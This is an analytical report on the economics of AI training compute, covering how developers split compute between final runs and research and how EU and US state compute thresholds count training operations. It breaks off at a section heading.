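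Developers shifted away from ever larger pre-training runs, but only temporarily. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* relayed Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to a shortage of chips and cheaper ways to improve performance. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly a measurement artefact. If the curve is right, it fits companies moving between pre-training and other kinds of training as the returns to each change. It would also be evidence against Ord's suggestion that the industry may be losing its ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

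Better algorithms can also lower loss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), relays a clarification that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

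### Cheap imitation and open models

A developer can recover the cost of a large run only while customers will pay extra for the model. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. That December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. One reason for such declines is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a better model's answers.

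A large run therefore has little time to earn back its cost. Suppose a new model earns $100 million a month above its running costs, and that margin shrinks sevenfold each year as cheaper models catch up. The model would earn at most about $620 million above its running costs, however long the developer sold it. That would cover a training run like Grok 4's, but not one that cost twice as much.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open models had reached frontier performance and that large-scale pre-training no longer gives anyone a lasting advantage. The second claim has held up badly. Since Grogan wrote in March 2026, OpenAI has credited its breakthroughs in mathematics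 to a model with lower pre-training loss.

The owner of a large model is also well placed to profit from imitating it. The owner can distil the model before anyone else has access, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus, and sell the cheaper version.

Customers may also be slow to switch. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues model a company that builds a product on one developer's model and learns its strengths and weaknesses. That experience makes it cheaper to keep adapting the same model than to start again with a rival's. Open models benefit from this too, and by August 2026 people had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. But openness also makes it easier for customers to leave, because a developer's published tools and methods can help them adapt a competitor's model. In the theory, a developer may therefore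 restrict access to keep its customers.

How much open models hold down prices depends on whether companies that can afford large runs keep releasing the resulting models for free. Meta released Llama's weights through 2025, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights, offering it only through its own apps and a developer API of the kind companies charge for.

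## Do developers put most of their compute into the largest runs?

Developers probably do not put most of their compute into their largest runs. At the three companies for which outsiders have usable figures, the final training runs of all released models accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of spending on research and development compute. Across the industry, models within a factor of ten of the largest one account for about 90% of the compute in the most comprehensive public database, but that share would be just as high if developers had no preference for large runs.

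### What a bias would look like

If a training run became cheaper per FLOP, or brought higher returns, as it grew, developers would have a reason to cancel mid-sized runs and put the compute into the largest one. The largest run's share of compute would rise over time, and there would be few models between the small experiments and the largest runs. Companies with bigger budgets would also spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs.

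The share of compute that goes to the largest runs depends on what the total includes. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, which was 10% of its spending on R&D compute and 7% of its spending on all compute, including compute used to serve customers. A database of released models contains only final runs, so the same $500 million would be 100% of OpenAI's total there.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their compute

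Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its stock market filing. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI's compute spending was split in 2024 from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion of research compute, written off over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so counted it as $2 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split between R&D and inference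 at roughly even.

| Company and period | All compute | Serving customers | R&D and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most 44% | at least half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27% | at least 66% |

The R&D share fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic. Neither change is evidence about large runs, because R&D compute covers everything from a giant training run to an employee using Claude to write code. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't break R&D compute down into final runs and experiments or explain how it decides the split. However, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the measures that the company wants independent evaluators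 to monitor.

Final runs were probably a small part of Anthropic's half-year total of $5.93 billion, because most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less, as IT之家 reported. A commenter on backslashN's post suspects that the exceptions are Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and probably Claude Opus 5.5. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, or less than 2% of the total. Ten such runs, or one run of 10^27 FLOP, would cost about 17% of it.

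### Final runs at three companies

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending on R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released. Denain and Wu matched each spending period to releases one quarter later, since a developer pays for compute months before a model comes out. They estimated the cost of each final run by the rental method, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

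| Company | R&D compute over a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI's budget was 23 to 35 times larger than those of the other two companies, yet OpenAI put the smallest share into final runs. A pull towards the largest runs would produce the opposite pattern. But three companies is a small sample, and there is another explanation. Companies behind the frontier can copy what has worked for the leaders and skip some experiments. MiniMax's share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't, since it is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without that model, the share falls to 12.2%.

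These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. If a dollar spent on a final run bought twice as many FLOP as a dollar spent on experiments, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be about 17% of its FLOP.

A more serious problem is that "final run" means a run behind a released model. If a company trains a very large model and uses it only to train a smaller one, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus, the larger run counts as R&D, not as a final run. The companies may therefore put more compute into very large runs than the table suggests, though nobody outside them knows how much more.

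Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier for development compute, 2.2, implies that the final run takes about 45% of the compute used to develop a model. OpenAI's 9.6% implies a multiplier of about 10. The two are not strictly comparable, because the multiplier covers the development of one model, while the 9.6% covers all of the company's R&D compute, including research for later models. Still, doubling the compute used in a company's final runs will greatly underestimate its R&D compute.

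### How compute is spread over models

Model databases can reveal whether there are few mid-sized models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used 296 models released from 2017 to 2023 from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. For each year, they calculated what share of all the listed training compute went to models of a given size or smaller. On logarithmic scales the results fall close to a straight line, which corresponds to this formula:

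share of compute in models of size m or smaller = (m ÷ size of the largest model)^k

The exponent k was between about 0.9 and 1.1 in each year. If k is 1, models more than a tenth the size of the largest take 90% of the compute. In 2023, when the largest model was Gemini Ultra, their share was also 90%.

This apparently strong concentration follows from arithmetic. A developer who trains one model with 1 unit of compute, one with 10 and one with 100 puts 90% of the compute into the largest, despite training the same number of models at each size. A k of 1 means that developers train equal numbers of models in each tenfold range of size. At a k of 1.1, each range has about 26% more models than the one below it, and at 0.9 about 21% fewer.

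Kumar and Manning's counts can be sorted into narrower bands to check for a gap below the largest models:

| Year | Models at 32–100% of the largest | 10–32% | 3–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2021 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| 2022 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 2023 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

There is no gap, and in every year each of the lower bands had more models than the top one. The lower bands are probably undercounted, because smaller models are less likely to qualify as notable. But the counts mix companies with very different budgets, so a mid-sized model may be the largest its developer could afford.

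The largest model's share of the listed compute hasn't risen either. GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020, Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022, Gemini Ultra for about 37% in 2023 and GPT-4o for about 10% in 2024. The 2024 list was probably incomplete when Kumar and Manning used it, so GPT-4o's true share was probably lower. They expect more companies to train at the largest scale, and forecast that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest through 2028. That forecast assumes k stays near 1, so it isn't evidence that the spread will remain stable. They also tested their model on past years, but the test is weak because they had used those years to fit the model.

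Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the size of the largest run from the cost of the computing cluster, its performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute of other models is distributed relative to the largest run as it was in 2010–2024. That distribution varied a lot from year to year but had no clear trend, which is further evidence against a growing bias.

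Epoch AI also found that the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute had grown 11% a year since 2010, while the number of all notable models had grown 20% a year. It concludes that compute has become slightly less concentrated in the largest runs. But these growth rates are also consistent with compute becoming more concentrated, because the shrinking fraction of models near the top may still be using most of it. Epoch AI calls the 11% trend weak because a typical year had only about three models above the one-tenth threshold.

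### Training compute has grown faster than chip sales

The strongest evidence that the largest runs' share of compute is growing comes from two trends on Epoch AI's dashboard. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Taken at face value, these trends imply that the largest runs' share of newly sold compute doubles every year.

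Much of the gap disappears on closer inspection. Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so the comparison sets a long period that includes the boom against a short one that begins after it. Sales are also a poor measure of the compute in use, because chips keep working for years after someone buys them. Other measures are closer to the growth of training compute:

| Measure | Growth a year | Period |
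|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 4 times | 2024 and 2025 |
| From GPT-4's training run to Grok 4's | 3.9 times | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| World's installed AI compute | 3 times | 2025 |
| Compute sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI and the world. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the world's stock of compute threefold, the largest runs' share of the stock rises by 67% a year. More than half of that rise comes from frontier developers getting a larger share of the world's chips, and the rest from runs growing faster than the developers' own capacity. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, runs grew no faster than OpenAI's capacity, although xAI trained Grok 4.

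Spending gives a similar result. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of frontier training runs growing 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the largest runs were coming to dominate these companies' budgets, the cost of those runs would be growing clearly faster than either company's compute spending.

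A large run can still take up a large share of a company's chips for a few months. GPT-4.5 was probably trained from May to September 2024, and Epoch AI assumed it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. OpenAI's capacity grew that year from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to almost 390,000. If it grew steadily, the run used between a fifth and half of the company's compute while it lasted, but only around a tenth of what OpenAI had over the whole year. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity was about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, enough to supply the chip-hours for a run like Grok 4's in six days.

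Developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, which brings their share to about 80% within five years. After that, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year only by using a rising share of the developers' own compute. Developers would then appear to favour their largest runs, even if those runs were no cheaper per FLOP.

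### Explanations that don't involve price

Price could still have a small effect. A β of 0.9 would make the most profitable run about 17% larger, which would be too small to detect because the data are so noisy that the largest model's share of listed compute went from 15% to 37% in a single year. Any larger concentration would need another cause, and there are at least three candidates.

One is capability. If developers put compute wherever it improves a model most, they will build giant runs only when pre-training gives the best returns. OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 fits this well. Its new flagship, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on later stages, but new methods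 for training reasoning models then made the later stages much more productive. In Epoch AI's rough example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training with the new methods could match a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training with the old ones. A discount on very large runs wouldn't have made the $200 million version worthwhile.

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, despite the saving on the final run. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The share of OpenAI's R&D compute used for final runs may therefore have fallen in 2025, from 9.6% the year before.

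Competition can push developers toward giant runs or away from them. A developer might start a giant run because it fears that a rival will, but the run takes months, during which a rival can release something better. In 2025, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had no time to give a model as large as GPT-4.5 the new kind of training, which needs many experiments and a lot of carefully made data, so competition favoured a smaller run.

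Limits on staff attention would also make runs larger. Suppose a company's compute quadruples in a year while its research staff grows by half. Each researcher then has 2.7 times as much compute, and the easiest way to use it is to make every job bigger. This would enlarge small experiments as well as the top run, so it wouldn't leave a gap in size between them. Testing this would require data on the number and size of the jobs that a lab's researchers run, which nobody has published. Final runs used a low share of OpenAI's compute, which suggests that its staff had no trouble finding other uses for the chips.

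Size and quality have also diverged in models other than GPT-5. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold growth a year would have produced a 56-fold increase. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, yet their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家's account of Kaplan's data.

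Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. Larger runs could explain the sharp fall in the company's pre-training loss since GPT-5.3, but so could better algorithms.

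## What do current compute rules measure?

Current compute rules count operations, and none measures what a developer paid for its compute. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for AI models to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and use a company's yearly revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. A discount for large buyers therefore has no effect on who falls under these rules. Cost matters only indirectly, because one argument for counting FLOP is that the count tracks cost.

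| Rule | Compute line | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | in force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | the same | starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | the same | starts 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | none | revoked in January 2025 |
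| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations | compute cost over $100 million | vetoed in September 2024 |

### The European Union

The AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

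The compute threshold is a presumption, and the European Commission can depart from it in either direction. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue in its notification that its model is less capable than the compute implies, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

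The EU also uses training compute to settle two smaller questions. A model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which few companies would exceed.

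The Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technological change makes this necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and mostly delayed the rules for high-risk systems (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), but the consolidated text of that date still has 10^25.

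### Three American states

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the statute's text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A developer that trains such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

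According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents. They also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and excluded models below the compute threshold.

New York's RAISE Act began with tests based on cost. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models with more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that aligned the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier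 AI Developers* (2026). The definition of a large developer now depends on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The new text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same compute count and $500 million revenue threshold as California's law. It omits the $100 million test and the special rule for distilled models. Developers above 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must also publish a risk framework and file a disclosure statement with the state. Only large developers face penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

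Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the signed act, uses the same two tests. It requires every developer above the threshold to report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as the first state law to require such audits.

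The revenue test applies to the company and the compute test to the model, so combining them can give odd results. If a start-up with $20 million in revenue raised $1 billion and spent half of it on a training run as large as Grok 4's, its model would be far above 10^26 FLOP, but the start-up would have only the lighter duties. A company with $50 billion in revenue would have no duties for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than training costs, at least for listed companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford when investors pay for the compute.

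### The $100 million test

Two earlier American rules also set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more compute than that to tell the government about their training plans, how they secured the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

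California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, combined a compute threshold with a cost test. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and to be able to shut a model down. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud compute when training began. This is a standard-price cost, meaning compute multiplied by one reference price. A company with a 50% discount would have had to use the same market price as everyone else, so economies of scale for large buyers couldn't have moved a model out of scope.

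A standard price still changes over time. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, the price Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, and $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. The cost test would then have set the real threshold 40% above the one in FLOP. At $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year contract in March 2026, 10^26 FLOP costs about $91 million, and the real threshold falls to 1.1 × 10^26. Above about $2.57 an hour, the cost test would not have excluded any model above 10^26 FLOP. The law would thus have covered more models when a chip shortage raised prices and fewer when prices fell, even if the models stayed the same.

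### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler prefer compute as a first filter. Capability tests and risk estimates track risk better, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the number of users is unknown before release. They also consider compute hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a less capable model.

They argue that when a model crosses the compute threshold, the regulator should learn about it and the developer should have to spend money on understanding its risks. Tests of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs. Precautions that apply automatically are acceptable if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

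The scale exponent β affects only the argument that compute tracks cost, so that compute rules spare small developers. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs the estimated $7 million and β is between 0.94 and 1.04, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $61 million and $77 million, close to the estimated $70 million. That error is small enough for a rule meant to separate university groups from giant companies.

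Falling prices are a bigger problem for the cost argument. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $32 million two years later. Heim and Koessler recognise that a fixed threshold would therefore come to cover poorer developers, and they count this as a reason to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

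In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued against these rules because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and because people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. A fixed FLOP threshold could therefore soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her essay raised relevant problems but misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which don't have to measure risk if they are used only to decide which models get a closer look.

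The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers lose some time and money on reports and tests, and in the EU they can contest the classification. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to examine them. The EU can designate such a model, but the three state laws define a frontier model by compute alone. This concern was no longer hypothetical by 2026, and Hooker was right on this point, at least about the American threshold, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier that year used less than 10^26 FLOP.

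This also weakens a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommended the change in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They thought 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. But a threshold of 10^26 would have missed some of the most advanced models of 2026.

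Their other suggestion has held up better. A threshold could follow the frontier, for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run, with a review twice a year. If Grok 4 is the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would cover about the right number of models, since Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 a year within a factor of ten of the largest. But the threshold could rise because one developer announced a giant run, so developers couldn't be sure whether a model they were planning would exceed it. Erben and colleagues mention the trend in frontier compute as a steadier reference.

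### Which operations count?

A threshold is only as precise as the rule for counting towards it. The three state laws list the original run and later changes to the model, with little further detail. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published for the AI Act are much fuller, and offer two methods. The first uses the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × rated speed × average utilisation

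The second, for ordinary language models, is the 6 × parameters × tokens formula that Hao and Merrill also use. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just enough for the model to count as general-purpose.

The Commission's figures for an H100 are a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in 23 days and 10^26 in about 234 days. The hypothetical $42 million run described earlier, with 10,000 chips for 90 days, would total about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

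The Commission allows the estimate to be off by up to 30%, so a provider that calculates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the 10^25 threshold. This tolerance is larger than the 21% saving that a tenfold increase in scale would bring at a β of 0.9. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. An H100 is rated for about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so two developers who rent the same chips at the same price can pay very different amounts for the same amount of compute as the Commission counts it.

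Deciding which compute to count toward a model's total is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of, and because developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be impractical. That was reasonable in 2024, but reinforcement learning has since used an amount of compute comparable to pre-training in at least one model, Grok 4. A model that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for each would be below the American threshold on Heim and Koessler's count and above it on the statutory count, which includes both.

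The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data (training data produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. It doesn't have to count compute used to generate public synthetic data, test the finished model, do exploratory research, or run failed experiments that only taught the staff something. It also doesn't have to count compute used to train a teacher model, which a smaller model imitates in distillation.

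An invented project makes the differences concrete. The amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the American threshold is 10.

| Part of the project | Compute | Pre-training only | Commission's guidelines | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4 | counted | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | – | counted | counted |
| Generating private data, including discarded samples | 1 | – | counted | counted |
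| Abandoned versions of the model | 2 | – | – | counted |
| Training the teacher model | 8 | – | – | counted |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 7 | 17 |

The same project totals 4, 7 or 17 depending on what is counted, and only the last is above the American threshold. No plausible economy of scale would change its cost by a factor of four. The right total depends on the threshold's purpose. Abandoned versions don't make the released model more capable, so a rule about capability can ignore them. But they do cost money, so a rule meant to find well-resourced developers should include them.

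Teacher models are harder to account for, because their compute does contribute to the final product. If a rule excludes that compute, a developer can train a large model, keep it private and release a smaller one with much of the large one's capabilities. If a rule counts it in full, a tiny model that runs on a phone is treated as a frontier model whenever its teacher was one, and the same training is counted again for every student. California's law partly avoids this problem because it applies to any developer that trains a frontier model, even an unreleased one, and requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use. But the smaller model still needs no report of its own if its compute stays below 10^26 operations.

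### Seven principles for counting

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, favour counting compute across the whole project. Their main worry is that developers will arrange their work so that it looks small. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. That figure left out the compute used for R1, a stronger DeepSeek model that helped train V3.

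Their seven principles overlap with the Commission's guidelines in some places and conflict in others:

| Principle | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spent on the project | Count compute that adds to capabilities, without teacher training or failed experiments |
| Leave out free, open resources that already exist | Leave out public synthetic data, but count the training of any existing model built into the new one |
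| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Leave out evaluations and red-teaming, but count all training that changes the model |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Allow a 30% error |
| Require itemised reports that an auditor can check | Expect providers to document methods, assumptions and uncertainty |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Compute only |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" |

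The third row matters for safety work, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with crimes. The Commission's rule counts this training because it updates the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt it so that developers don't skip it to stay below a threshold. The exemption would give developers a reason to label ordinary training as safety work, so Casper and colleagues want an auditable justification for each claim.

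Casper and colleagues compared their principles with a draft of the Commission's guidelines and approved of its counting teacher models. The final version, published in July 2025, excludes teacher training. It is now closer to the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, a body that major AI companies set up. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum's 2024 brief also lets developers leave out a teacher's training. The Forum agrees with them about open resources and reasonable estimates. They object that, between them, the Forum and the Commission's draft also left out discarded branches of a project and some repeated calculations, which gives developers room to move work out of the count. Heim and Koessler recommended the Forum's method, reasoning that the exact rules aren't critical when training compute grows fourfold a year. That is true for a model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but a developer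 near the threshold can gain a lot from a favourable rule.

The exemption for open resources also needs a limit. Otherwise, a developer could publish a partly trained model and then build on it without counting the earlier compute, which would divide one large run into two smaller ones. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

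A large buyer's discount could affect a compute count in only a few cases. One is when a developer buys answers from another company's model and knows only what it paid. It then has to convert dollars into FLOP at a market price, so a 30% bulk discount would make its estimate for the purchased work 30% too low.

Casper and colleagues want compute rules reviewed every three to six months. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions once a year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Under AGORA's copy of the statute, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour FLOP over the price a developer actually paid, which is usually a trade secret.

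The sixth principle would restore a cost test. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds, but Casper and colleagues want either one to be enough, because developers can trade compute for money. For example, they can pay people to write data instead of using a lot of compute to generate it more cheaply with a model. With thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, and at Heim and Koessler's prices, a developer that spends $150 million on expert-written data and trains with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have total costs of about $185 million but stay under the compute threshold. Another that uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and little else would spend about $84 million and stay under the cost threshold. SB 1047 would have covered neither model, but a rule with independent thresholds would cover both.

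## Should a governance metric correct for economies of scale?

A threshold that counts operations doesn't need to correct for economies of scale, because a discount changes the price of each FLOP, not the number a developer uses. A threshold set in dollars paid does need a correction, because otherwise the developer with the cheapest compute can train the largest model before the rule applies. Charging large developers enough to cancel their discount would go further than correcting the threshold, but it would require a much more accurate estimate of β than anyone has.

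### One threshold, two prices

Suppose two developers train on H100s at hypothetical prices of $1.50 per chip-hour for developer A and $3.00 for developer B. Under a cost threshold of $100 million, A can use 67 million chip-hours before the rule applies, and B only 33 million. At the European Commission's assumed speed for an H100, that is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for A and 6 × 10^25 for B, so the threshold allows A twice as much compute.

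A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to both developers after 56 million chip-hours. A cost threshold of $100 million, calculated at a standard price of $2.25 per chip-hour, applies to both after 44 million chip-hours, whatever they actually paid.

| Threshold | Chip-hours allowed, A | Chip-hours allowed, B | Paid by then, A | Paid by then, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, actual cost | 67 million | 33 million | $100 million | $100 million |
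| 10^26 FLOP | 56 million | 56 million | $84 million | $169 million |
| $100 million at a standard $2.25 | 44 million | 44 million | $67 million | $133 million |

If each developer uses 60 million chip-hours, their models have the same training compute. The actual-cost threshold covers B's model and exempts A's, which makes no sense in a rule about risk. The threshold is little better at sparing developers with little money. A probably got its low price by promising to buy compute for years, so its bill for one run understates its resources.

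Size alone is unlikely to explain a twofold price gap. If A paid half as much per chip-hour only because it ordered ten times as much, β would be about 0.70, well below the range of 0.94 to 1.04 that the evidence supports. Google's published discount for a three-year commitment is 55%, so contract length could account for the whole gap. If β were 0.9 and A bought ten times as much as B, A would pay $2.38 per chip-hour and could use 42 million chip-hours to B's 33 million. A formula that corrected only for size would leave most of the distortion in place, while a compute threshold removes all of it.

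### Comparing the candidates

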